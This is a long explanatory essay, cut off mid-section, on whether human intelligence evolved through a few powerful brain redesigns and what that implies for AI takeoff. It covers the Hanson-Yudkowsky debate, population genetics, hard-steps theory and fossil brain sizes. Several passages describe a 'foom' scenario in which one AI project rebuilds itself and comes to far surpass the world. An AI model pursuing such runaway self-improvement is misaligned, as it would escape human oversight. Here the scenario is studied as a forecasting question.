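# Did natural selection find general intelligence through a dense sequence of architectural insights, and does the answer carry over to AI?

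## What is being asked, and four competing answers

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Their brains have the same major parts, though the human brain is three to four times as large. Chimpanzees use simple tools and learn some habits from each other, but they have not built on these over generations to develop a technology. Only humans went on to farm, write and build machines. Something changed fairly quickly in the human line, with enormous effects, and researchers still disagree about what it was.

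People who forecast AI care about the answer because of an analogy. If natural selection reached human intelligence through a series of powerful changes in the brain's organisation, AI researchers may find similar changes, and the first project to do so could pull far ahead of the others. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this unlikely, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks something like it quite likely, and they have argued about it since 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, collected most of their exchanges in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

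Hanson put the central question most sharply in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), where he asked how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. An architectural insight, in this sense, is a change in how a mind or learning system is organised that improves its performance on many tasks at once. Minds can also improve through scale or content. Scale means more of the same components, such as neurons and synapses in a brain, or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and computation in an AI. Content is the particular knowledge and skills a mind inherits, learns or copies from others. A child who learns long division gains content, while an animal whose cortex doubles in size with the same wiring gains scale. A new way for a brain to hold one idea in mind while comparing it with another would be an architectural change if it helped with everything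 from tracking prey to planning a journey.

The boundaries between these answers are not sharp. In his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson said that he would call most of what is in a powerful mind "content" where Yudkowsky might call it "architecture", and that a million little pieces of architecture are more or less content.

### Three claims in one

The idea that evolution reached human intelligence through a dense sequence of architectural insights contains three claims: the changes were architectural, each was powerful, and they came close together compared with the history before them. Each claim could be false on its own. If the human brain were a chimpanzee brain with more neurons, there would have been no significant architectural change, even if the growth was fast and had large effects. If hundreds of small rewirings each helped a little, the changes would be architectural and quick,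 but no single one would have put its owner far ahead. If there were several major redesigns, such as one in early vertebrates, one in early mammals and one in apes, they would be architectural and powerful, but not dense, because more than a hundred million years would separate them.

The density claim is easily confused with a different claim about the whole history of life. In a June 2008 post, Yudkowsky identified a "tiny handful" of events in which the products of natural selection changed how selection itself worked, including the appearance of cells, DNA and sexual recombination. He argued that each event opened a new epoch. Hanson replied that the fossil record fits this account badly. Of five dramatic events between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago, from the first cells to the first animals, he could match perhaps two to Yudkowsky's list.

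Whoever was right about that, improvements to selection are distinct from improvements to brains. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, held that selection worked in essentially the same way throughout mammalian evolution, with no change comparable to the invention of sex, while the brains of hominins (the human lineage after its split from that of chimpanzees) kept improving without any sign of slowing. Great changes can be frequent in the last few million years even if they are rare over the full four billion.

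The same holds for hard steps, evolutionary steps on the way to intelligent life whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time available. Yudkowsky accepted that there may have been some early on, perhaps at the origin of self-replication or of multicellular life. The stretch from *Australopithecus*, an early small-brained hominin, to *Homo sapiens* is too short to be a plausible hard step, so even if apes take billions of years to evolve, humans might follow relatively quickly.

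None of this establishes that the hominin line passed through a dense run of large insights. Steady improvement isn't enough to show that, because ten big changes and a thousand small ones can produce much the same curve.

### How the question arose

Most of the early debate took place on Overcoming Bias, a blog Hanson and Yudkowsky shared. In November 2008 Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. They agreed on much else, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that some people should already be working on making it safe.

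A few days later, Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) brought chimpanzees into the debate. It is a dialogue between two observers who have never seen an intelligence and are trying to guess what the new "hominids" will do. The sceptic points out that chimpanzees share about 95% of their genome with hominids, and concludes that they ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer can only guess at why they might not be. Learning during childhood might compound. Thinking might have a threshold, so that one missing part makes a very large difference in ability. Or the hominids might have started down a steep slope in the genetic landscape, "involving many changes in sequence", which chimpanzees had not yet reached. That last guess is about as close as the 2008 debate came to the idea of a dense sequence, and Yudkowsky offered it as one possibility among several. Hanson gave a simpler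 answer in the comments, which was that useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees had no way to copy whatever hominids had stumbled on.

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, when many more people were undecided. Hanson compared a mind to New York City, whose quality lies in thousands of little things and not in its street plan. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a design and a function. He guessed from his reading in cognitive science that researchers needed "about ten more insights" to build a working AI, certainly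 more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He admitted that this was one of his more intuitive judgements.

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky then tried to turn the argument into a question about returns, asking how much further improvement a mind gets from each improvement it makes to itself. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Hanson repeated his objection. He asked what would let one small project innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, which is already trying as hard as it can.

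### Why the size of an insight matters

Hanson doubts that there will be a local takeoff, or "foom", in which one AI project quickly goes from modest ability to far surpassing the rest of the world. He gave a fair account of how it would happen. A team finds a powerful insight and builds an AI around it. The AI then searches for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, finds one, rebuilds itself and continues. Eventually it learns so well that after a few weeks it knows more than everyone else. Hanson excluded advantages that all the competitors would have, such as the speed of silicon or the ease of editing code, because they wouldn't put any one project ahead.

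A made-up example shows how the size of each insight affects a lucky team's lead. Suppose a thousandfold improvement separates a feeble AI from a formidable one, and each team makes discoveries at random. If the improvement takes ten insights, each one doubles performance. Halfway along, the average team has five. A team one standard deviation luckier has a little over seven, which makes it nearly five times as capable. If the same improvement takes a thousand insights, each one adds about 0.7%. When the average team has five hundred, the lucky team has about 522 and leads by only 17%, because luck averages out over many small insights. Leaks shrink the lead further. Hanson said at Jane Street that a team may well have thirty insights its rivals lack, but the rivals will have thirty of their own.

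Besides the size of the gains, Yudkowsky's report considered secrecy, the number of leading projects, and whether different AIs are similar enough to exchange improvements. Speed also matters, because if a discovery delivered its full benefit within five seconds, no rival would happen to make it in the same five seconds. During the debate, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept switching between two objections: that there is no great gap in ability above the human level, and that many teams would cross the gap together. The complaint has some merit, because human evolution is mainly evidence about whether large gains exist and how close together they lie, and is much weaker evidence about whether companies keep secrets.

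### The reasons on each side in 2011

After the Jane Street debate Hanson wrote down six reasons that he took Yudkowsky to have for thinking that very powerful architectural insights remain undiscovered:

- Human abilities at very different mental tasks rise and fall together, which points to a common factor, the one that IQ tests measure.
- People make many specific mistakes in reasoning.
- Humans have completely dominated chimpanzees.
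- Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society.
- People invented science, and it brought progress in many unrelated fields.
- Researchers who aim at artificial general intelligence concentrate on architectures and share little content.

Hanson answered that the abilities behind the IQ factor can be correlated for mundane reasons. People who are clever in one way may marry people who are clever in another, skill at one task may help with others, or some general resource in brain chemistry may vary from person to person. None of these requires a feature of brain design that high scorers have and low scorers lack. This fits Yudkowsky's own argument in the same debate that all healthy humans share the same complex mental machinery. If a mechanism needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten. Yudkowsky himself called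 the IQ factor "pretty weak evidence", and it does little to explain how humans came to differ from apes.

Yudkowsky saw science as a core trick that, once people had it, let them produce specialised knowledge in one field after another. Hanson replied that science required no change to the brain, and that similar behaviour had probably appeared many times before and come to nothing, because science needs enough people in good enough contact. He seems right about the brain. By the definitions above, science is content, something people learn from each other. But it is an awkward example for Hanson too, because it has very wide scope, and his general view is that such content contributes little of the total.

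Hanson's replies about chimpanzees are uneven. He credits human dominance to culture, which brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it. To explain why chimpanzees do no useful work in human society, he points out that people have domesticated very few animals and that most animals refuse to take orders. That may explain why chimpanzees do not do simple jobs such as sweeping floors. But when Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees could be innovators, Hanson said only that many laboratory jobs do not take much intelligence.

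Hanson gave five reasons for thinking powerful architectural insights are rare. First, studies of economic and technical innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that the few with wide scope usually need many small ones to support them. Second, whatever first set humans apart sped up growth in the population they could support, as farming and industry did later, but did not immediately let them support more people. He inferred that any change in the brain must mainly have helped innovations spread. Third, older AI researchers tend to see each new architecture as a rearrangement of earlier ones. Fourth, Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, a self-modifying program that Yudkowsky admired, concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. Fifth, most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

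Only one of the five points, about population growth, concerns human origins, and it relies on a contested reading of prehistory. The last three were claims about AI as it stood in 2011, and they can be tested against what has happened since.

### Four answers

Yudkowsky is the main defender of the view that human intelligence came from a few powerful design changes. In 2013 he wrote that most of what separates humans from chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic". He argues that strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much faster. This argument is only suggestive, because by his own figure the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and an organ that needs so much energy can grow only as fast as the diet allows.

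He thinks modest changes to an old design had outsized effects, which is not quite what the phrase "dense sequence of architectural insights" implies. At Jane Street he said that five million years had left no time for major changes to brain architecture, and he described human intelligence as the last layer of icing on a cake that chimpanzees share. The modest changes still count as architectural if they helped with many tasks at once, even if no new organ appeared. Two brains could therefore look alike in a scanner and still differ in the way he has in mind.

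A second answer is that scale produced human intelligence. On this view, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain with far more neurons. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky took this position. Its best-known advocate is the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts the neurons in the brains of different species. Yudkowsky warns in his report that scale and design are hard to separate. If a better design gets more out of each neuron, extra neurons become more useful, and selection will favour a bigger brain. Growth in brain size would therefore also be expected if design was improving.

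Hanson's own account is that humans crossed a threshold in cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that people pass on and improve until no individual could have invented it alone. He says he is deferring to specialists on this, a prominent one being the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hanson suggested in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that modest gains in watching others, mapping their movements onto one's own, and controlling the hands and voice would have been enough for our ancestors to cross the threshold.

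If that is right, a lineage may make that gain only once. In 2011 he had asked Yudkowsky, "How many more of those are there?" Yudkowsky granted that any credit for a Moon landing that goes to large populations and writing cannot also go to better individual brains. But he thought humans might be only 1% of the way past the threshold, since they still cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another. He also asked why the printing press brought such large returns if speech and writing had already produced most of them.

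The remaining answer, also Hanson's, is that the brain is a toolbox. On this view intelligence consists of a great many mental modules, each useful for a fair range of tasks and none fully general, and brains improve by gaining modules and refining the ones they have. Hanson argues by analogy with schools, firms and whole economies, where he sees most of the value in a large number of specific tools and rather little in the most general ones. If intelligence has 100,000 parts rather than ten, hardly any of them can account for much of it. He suspects that people believe in a few big parts because they picture intelligence as the mathematician John von Neumann, and assume that about five things in his mind must have been better than in other people's.

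Hanson models the toolbox on the metabolism of single-celled organisms, which make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. The surplus takes resources to make, but it gives blind variation more combinations to try. A brain with spare modules could be flexible in the same way, without any overall design.

The toolbox and cultural threshold views are compatible, because a species could accumulate small improvements for millions of years until it had enough of them for its members to copy one another reliably. Hanson holds both views. He has said that important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates would shift his position.

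The table lists what each answer predicts. Hanson and Yudkowsky made few of these predictions explicitly, so most are inferred from their positions. The truth could be a mixture of the answers, and some of the predictions overlap. For example, a finding of many genetic changes of small effect would fit both of Hanson's views, and only evidence about behaviour could then distinguish them.

| Answer | Fossils and tools | Brains | Genes | Behaviour |
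|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few powerful design changes | Abrupt advances in several skills at once, close together in time if the sequence was dense | New circuits, cell types or connections that size alone does not explain | A small number of variants with large effects on how the brain develops or works | A single human outperforms apes on many unrelated tasks, including unfamiliar ones that nobody has taught |
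| Scaling of an existing design | Skills advance roughly in step with brain size | Neuron numbers and proportions match those of a primate brain enlarged to human size | Changes mostly in genes that control how many neurons form and for how long the brain grows | Humans lead by degree on most tasks, and species with more neurons do better in general |
| A threshold in cumulative culture | Long periods of little change, then tools that build on earlier tools; advances follow population and contact more than brain size | Modest differences, mainly in systems for imitation, speech and attention to others | Little genetic change at the time when technology speeds up | Young children far surpass apes at learning from others and only slightly at solving physical problems alone |
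| Many small improvements to a toolbox | Different skills appear at different dates, with no single turning point | Small differences across many regions | Many variants, each with a small effect | An uneven profile, with humans far ahead on some tasks and level or behind on others |

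## Theory: how fast selection can stack up improvements, and what timing reveals

Six million years is about 240,000 generations, at 25 years each. Population genetics, the mathematics of how gene variants spread, can be used to estimate roughly how many improvements could have followed one another in that time. A separate theory, which physicists and economists developed to estimate how common intelligent life might be, deals with how lucky those improvements were.

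### How long one improvement takes

*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) relied on two standard results about a new mutation whose bearers have, on average, 1 + *s* times as many children as everyone else. For example, *s* = 0.03 means 3% more children. The mutation has a probability of about 2*s* of reaching fixation, which means that every member of the population carries it. If it does, fixation takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm.

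The first result, which goes back to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane in 1927, is low because a new mutation starts in a single individual, which may die young or happen to pass on the other copy of the gene. A 3% advantage barely changes those odds, so about 94 of every 100 such mutations die out. Once a mutation is common enough for luck to average out, it spreads exponentially. It takes about ln(*N*)/*s* generations to get from one copy to half the population, and just as long again to replace the old variant in the other half.

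For *s* = 0.03 and *N* = 500,000, the formula gives 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. Population size makes little difference, since a population of 100,000 would still need 768 generations. The size of the advantage matters much more. If each improvement could start spreading only after the previous one had finished, six million years would allow roughly 270 improvements of 3% each, but only about nine of 0.1%. The table gives the figures for a population of 500,000.

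| Advantage (*s*) | Chance that a new mutation spreads | Generations to spread | Improvements one after another in six million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 525 | about 460 |
| 3% | 6% | 875 | about 270 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,624 | about 90 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,245 | about 9 |

These counts leave out the wait for the right mutation. By the figures in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a particular change to one letter of DNA may occur only once in a hundred generations, even in a population of a million. If only 6% of those mutations spread through the population, the average wait for a successful one is nearly 1,700 generations, which is longer than it then takes to spread. Adding that wait cuts 270 improvements to about 90. But many different mutations might do the same job, which would make the wait much shorter. Readers of the post also pointed out that the 2*s* rule assumes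 a small advantage, a population of constant size and a mutation that works in a single copy. So 270 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Improvements that depend on one another

In a species that reproduces sexually, most improvements can spread at the same time. A variant that sharpens memory and another that strengthens the grip can start in different families and later end up in the same bodies. Variants have to spread one after another only when one is useless without the other.

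Suppose variant B gives a 5% advantage to individuals who also carry variant A, and no advantage to anyone else. While only 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%, compared with 10% if everyone carried A. B has to wait until A is common, and a variant C that needs both has to wait for B. Yudkowsky calls the length of such a chain its serial depth, and considers it one of the tightest limits on what selection can build.

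The steps in a chain can overlap somewhat. When a reader asked whether A had to reach every individual, Yudkowsky granted that selection would favour B significantly once half the population carried A. A variant with a 3% advantage reaches half the population in about 440 generations, so the ceiling of 270 roughly doubles. There is less room for overlap when machinery has many parts. If an eye needs a hundred genes and each is present in 99% of individuals, only 37% of individuals will have all hundred.

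The human brain looks much like a larger chimpanzee brain, which might otherwise count against Yudkowsky's view. Hominins probably competed with their brains far more than most animals do, so selection on their brains should have been unusually intense, and someone who had never seen an intelligent species evolve might expect it to produce a complex new organ. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky used serial depth to explain why it didn't. Intense selection can spread each variant faster and spread more variants in parallel, but it cannot do much to shorten a long chain of improvements that each depend on the one before. On his account, a species therefore consists mostly of "a deep, still pool of complexity", with a froth of independent improvements on the surface.

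This is a good explanation, and it supports his remark at Jane Street that there had been no time for major changes to the brain's architecture. The real number of dependent steps was probably much smaller than a few hundred, but that still leaves room for a short series of redesigns that put old parts to new use. If there were ten, the number of insights he guessed AI still needed, each would have had 24,000 generations, enough for 27 dependent mutations in a row, each with a 3% advantage, and any number of independent ones. The theory therefore allows for a dense sequence of architectural changes if each was fairly shallow, but it gives no reason to think that one occurred.

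Serial depth also suggests that most genetic changes in the hominin line were independent of one another, as we would expect from Hanson's toolbox view. But one rewiring could have mattered more than a thousand small refinements, and we can't tell from these formulas whether it did.

### Haldane's limit

In *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957), Haldane argued that a species can replace only so many gene variants at once, because each replacement requires some individuals without the better variant to die or fail to breed.

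The size of this cost follows from a short calculation. When a fraction *p* of the population has the better variant, about *s*(1 − *p*) of the population fails to reproduce in that generation for lack of it, and *p* rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives a cost of 1/*p* per unit increase in *p*, and adding this up over the whole spread gives a total of ln(1/*p*₀), where *p*₀ is the starting fraction. The total doesn't depend on the advantage *s*, because stronger selection removes more individuals per generation but takes fewer generations. For a variant that starts at one in a million, the failures to reproduce add up to about 14 times the population's size. The total is higher for variants that help only when inherited from both parents, and Haldane took 30 as a typical figure. With that figure, a species that can withstand losing a tenth of each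 generation in this way can complete one replacement every 300 generations.

For hominins that would mean about 800 replacements in six million years, and these would have to cover feet, teeth, skin and resistance to disease as well as brains. That is a small number if human intelligence needed thousands of separate genetic improvements.

Biologists have found several ways around the limit. One is standing variation, the variants already present in a population before conditions change to favour them. For a variant that starts at 10% to spread through the population, selection requires deaths equal to only 2.3 times the population, a sixth of the number required for one that starts at one in a million. Such a variant also needs no new mutation and is unlikely to die out by chance. Another way is that a single death can count towards many replacements. If the worst-equipped tenth of each generation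 fails to breed, those individuals will tend to carry more than their share of inferior variants in many genes, and selection works against all of these at once.

The most important way around it is polygenic adaptation, in which a trait changes through small shifts in the frequency of many variants. Suppose brain size depended on 1,000 variants, each with a frequency of 50% and each adding the same tiny amount. If selection raised every frequency to 55%, the average brain would grow by about four and a half standard deviations, to a size that only about four individuals in a million had reached before. None of the variants would have reached fixation, and no new mutations would have been needed.

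Haldane's 300 generations is therefore not a firm speed limit. Polygenic adaptation can quickly enlarge a brain, lengthen childhood or adjust many existing abilities. It is less effective at assembling several new parts that work only together, because sexual reproduction breaks up such combinations in every generation until the parts are common. Rapid change in the hominin line is easier to explain if most of it was growth and adjustment of existing traits.

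### Did later improvements bring smaller gains?

Yudkowsky also argues from the two formulas that the benefit of each successful mutation cannot have dropped very far as hominin brains improved. If better brains had become much harder to improve, each new mutation would have brought a smaller advantage. Mutations with very small advantages mostly disappear, and the survivors spread slowly, so evolution would have stalled, but hominin brains kept improving.

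But *s* measures a mutation's effect on reproduction, not its effect on thinking. A mutation that makes someone 1% faster than everyone else could let them win every race, and might increase their number of children by far more than 1%. The same could be true of a mutation that makes someone slightly better at talking or scheming. Yudkowsky acknowledges a version of this problem in runaway sexual selection, where everyone wants the cleverest available mate and a tiny difference in ability brings a large reward. So improvements in thinking could have kept getting smaller while their effect on reproduction stayed large.

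Selection on brains may also have intensified. If hominins came to compete mainly on brains, each million years would have brought more selection for better ones than before. Yudkowsky accepts that this could explain the apparent acceleration in hominin brain growth without any increase in the value of each step. He mentions a 2007 claim that human genetic change had sped up a hundredfold since farming began, though he suspects that much of that change had to do with milk, wheat and sunlight. The wide gap between humans and chimpanzees could therefore come from many ordinary improvements under heavy selection. That would be much less encouraging for an AI project that hopes to pull ahead with a few extraordinary ones.

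### Locks, luck and hard steps

All of this assumes that hominin evolution went roughly as one would expect on average. But humans could be the product of extraordinary luck, and they could not tell this from their existence alone, because planets without that luck would have no one to observe the outcome.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain the problem with an example from Hanson. Someone has to open five combination locks, with one to five dials, by trying combinations at random. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Each person has one hour to open all five, and we hear only about the successful attempts. In Hanson's sample success, the two easy locks took about as long as usual. The other three took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours, and nobody could tell from these times which lock was the hardest. Even a lock with an average time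 of a million years would have taken about as long in a successful attempt.

This happens because a very hard lock has a tiny, constant chance of opening at any moment. If it does open within the hour, it is about equally likely to do so at any point in that hour. Its difficulty therefore determines how rarely it opens in time, but has almost no effect on when it opens in the cases where it does.

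The locks stand for the hard steps on the way to intelligent life. The physicist Brandon Carter first put the argument forward in 1983. His *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) gives the general result for *n* hard steps that must occur in order within a habitable period of length *T*. On planets where all the steps succeed, the average gap between steps and the average time left after the last one are both *T*/(*n* + 1), however hard each step is. Individual gaps vary widely, with a standard deviation about as large as the average gap.

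The habitable time left after intelligence evolved is evidence about the number of hard steps. Earth may remain habitable for another billion years or so before the ageing Sun makes it too hot. That is about a sixth of its total habitable period, so Carter's best estimate is between four and eight hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom report a similar calculation by Hanson, in which 1.1 billion years remain out of 5.5 billion. With seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early (0.8 to the seventh power). With twenty, it would be about 1%.

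### How likely is a short gap?

The same reasoning gives the probability that two hard steps fall close together. Given that all *n* succeed, their dates behave like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The first point lies beyond some distance *x* only if all *n* of them land in the remaining *T* − *x*, which has probability (1 − *x*/*T*)ⁿ. By symmetry, every gap between neighbouring points follows the same rule. The probability that a given gap is shorter than *x* is therefore

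1 − (1 − *x*/*T*)ⁿ.

With five hard steps, 5.5 billion years and a gap of six million years, this comes to about 0.5%. For the fifty million years Yudkowsky allows between mouse-like ancestors and humans, it is about 4.5%. He calls a hard step in that interval improbable but not quite impossible.

His firmer claim, that no hard step came after *Australopithecus*, is right for one kind of step but too strong for another. Suppose the decisive change became possible only once there were apes much like the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. If it was hard, it could have come at almost any time in the roughly billion years Earth had left. The chance of it coming within the first six million would be only about one in two hundred, about the same as before.

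But a hard step completed in the hominin line could have been possible long before hominins existed. Perhaps any fairly intelligent animal of the last few hundred million years could have evolved the same mental rearrangement, and only one lineage did. The gap would then be measured from the previous hard step. Carter counts the emergence of humans as the last of six hard steps, about 600 million years after the first large animals. By the formula above, a gap that short or shorter has a probability of about 44%, so it is unremarkable. Intelligent observers should also expect to appear soon after the last hard step, because no slow steps remain.

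Shulman and Bostrom conclude, more carefully, that there has been at most one hard step since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. That allows for one extremely lucky step, but the probability of fitting three hard steps into six million years is only about one in 80,000. If hominins did go through a dense sequence of architectural changes, nearly all of them must have been easy, in the sense that they would probably happen again on a similar planet with similar apes.

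That is a weak sense of "easy", since it covers both a step that typically takes ten thousand years and one that takes a hundred million. Hominin evolution could have consisted of ten redesigns, each with a typical wait of half a million years, a thousand refinements that came much faster, or steady growth with no redesign at all. The timing argument cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it can reveal only steps whose expected wait is comparable to the life of the planet.

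Lingam and Loeb (2018) point out in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* that the sharp division between easy and hard steps is a simplification. They describe a "long fuse" model in which evolution goes through a series of likely steps that each take a long time, so intelligence arrives slowly but almost inevitably. In their "many paths" model, a major change becomes likely because many routes lead to it. Either process could have produced the hominin record without any hard steps.

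### What our own existence can tell us

The amount of luck the record might hide also depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life follow it. In the other, workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever evolves one. In either universe, intelligent beings will find that evolution produced them.

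Philosophers have two main rules for reasoning about such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate them with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows all this wakes up, finds that she is in room 7, and has to estimate how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

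Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random pick from all the people who actually exist. Before seeing her room number, she thinks heads and tails are equally likely. A low number is certain after heads but has only a 1% chance after tails, so seeing one makes her about 99% confident in heads. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that her existence is itself evidence for possibilities with more people in them, so she starts out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. Seeing a low number cancels that out and leaves her at fifty-fifty.

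Under the first rule, the fact that humans evolved favours neither universe, but under the second it overwhelmingly favours the easy one, because that universe contains so many more beings like us. Even if all the other evidence made the hard universe a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, someone following the second rule should still bet heavily against it. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation, and the objection seems fair. The same rule would also make it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as one had given that idea any chance to begin with.

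Under the first rule, abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence, since our own existence doesn't guarantee that octopuses will be clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent, on branches that separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. The path from simple nervous systems to brains of this kind is therefore unlikely to contain an extraordinarily hard step. But the shared ancestor may already have had some lucky feature that all these lineages inherited, and octopus brains may work on principles that could never extend to human abilities.

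This evidence does not extend to hominins, because no other living species has reached the human level. Yudkowsky takes humanity's isolation as a sign that improvements did not get much harder along the way. If they had, he argues, other species should be close behind humans, much as countless species are poisonous and none has a monopoly on poison. But Shulman and Bostrom suggest a simpler explanation, that the first species to reach this level takes over the niche and prevents others from following. Humans may have done this to their closest rivals, since every other hominin is extinct. If so, the absence of competitors is weak evidence about how the difficulty of improvement changed.

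### Perhaps there were no hard steps

Scientists who study Earth's history have challenged the hard-steps model. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They grant that these events are spaced about as evenly as Carter's model predicts, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years. But they think something other than improbability may explain why each seems to have happened only once, and why humans appeared so late.

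An event may look unique because evidence of its repetitions has disappeared. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* independently acquired photosynthesis from free-living bacteria within the last 140 million years. Before discovering this, biologists long thought that complex cells had done so only once, more than a billion years ago. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with about half a million species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know the event had happened twice. In other cases, an event may have happened only once because the first lineage to make the breakthrough took all the available room, or changed the environment so much that no other lineage could repeat it.

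Mills and colleagues propose that each step had to wait for suitable conditions on Earth and then happened fairly readily. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably hold that much until about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history so far. Carter had treated all of that history as time in which humans might have evolved. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they suggest testing it by looking for signs of life in the atmospheres of distant planets.

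Other work shows how much the model depends on a few ancient dates. In 2021 Snyder-Beattie and colleagues analysed the timing of four major transitions and concluded that intelligent life is rare. According to *A Lonely Universe* in Inference, they found that this conclusion would not hold if life had emerged twice on Earth.

The oxygen explanation accounts for the timing of animals better than the timing of humans. If the air has been breathable for 400 million years, lack of oxygen cannot be why no species developed technology 200 million years ago. Something else caused the delay, and Mills and colleagues leave open whether it was a hard step, a long series of easy ones or some other environmental change.

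They do, however, question whether the final step was a single event. They see most of the differences between species as differences of degree, since many animals use tools, solve problems and learn from others. They also suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among the hominins, and that our own species then eliminated the rest. If it did evolve several times, the last transition was not hard either, and explaining it does not require even the one extraordinarily lucky event that Carter's model allows.

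## Fossils and stone tools: how brains and behaviour changed over time

Skulls and stone tools are the most direct evidence of whether hominin brains changed through redesign, refinement or growth alone, but this evidence is limited to how big brains were and how hard the most durable tools were to make.

### Three million years of growth

Brains decay, but the inside of a skull follows the brain's surface so closely that its volume is a reliable guide to brain size. The table's figures are rounded. The volumes for *Australopithecus*, Neanderthals, *Homo sapiens* and the two small-brained species at the bottom come from *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. The starting date for *Homo erectus* comes from IFLScience's *Oldest Ever Homo Erectus Fossils Dating To 2 Million Years Old* (2026).

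| Species | Lived (approximate) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* (several species) | 4.2 to 2 million years ago | 450 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4 to 1.5 million years ago | 600 |
| *Homo erectus* | 2 million to 100,000 years ago | 600 to 1,200 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000 to 200,000 years ago | 1,100 to 1,400 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,350 to 1,500 |
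| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago to the present | 1,350 to 1,500 |
| *Homo naledi* | about 300,000 years ago | 465 to 610 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 to 50,000 years ago | 430 |

*Australopithecus* walked upright for some two million years with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, which is about 400 cubic centimetres. Nearly all the growth in brain size came later. At first bodies grew too, but over the last 500,000 years brains grew more independently of them. According to Tattersall (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the average for our species peaked at 1,499 cubic centimetres late in the Old Stone Age and has fallen since, so farming, writing and science all came after the peak.

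*Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* show that brain growth was not inevitable. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores and stood about a metre tall, made fairly sophisticated tools with a brain the size of an australopithecine's. This is evidence against the view that size alone determines what a brain can do, though stone tools are a rough measure of intelligence.

### Gradual or in jumps?

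Palaeontologists have long disagreed about whether hominin brains grew steadily or in bursts. In the burst model, known as punctuated equilibrium, species hardly change for long periods and then change quickly, typically when a new species splits off. If brains had grown this way, each burst might mark a redesign of the brain.

Du, Zipkin and colleagues, in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (2018), compared six models of how hominin brain size changed from 3.2 million to 500,000 years ago. They averaged brain volumes over steps of 200,000 years. GW Today's *Human Brain Size Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years* (2018) gives the sample as 94 fossils. One model was a steady trend, one a random walk and one fluctuation around a fixed size. The other three began with a fixed size and switched once to a different pattern. The steady trend fitted best by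 a wide margin and accounted for about 68% of the variation.

They then looked at how the increase came about. Average hominin brain size can rise because existing lineages evolve bigger brains, a big-brained species appears or a small-brained one dies out. Growth within lineages accounted for 88% of the increase when they sorted the fossils into few species, and 64% when they sorted them into many.

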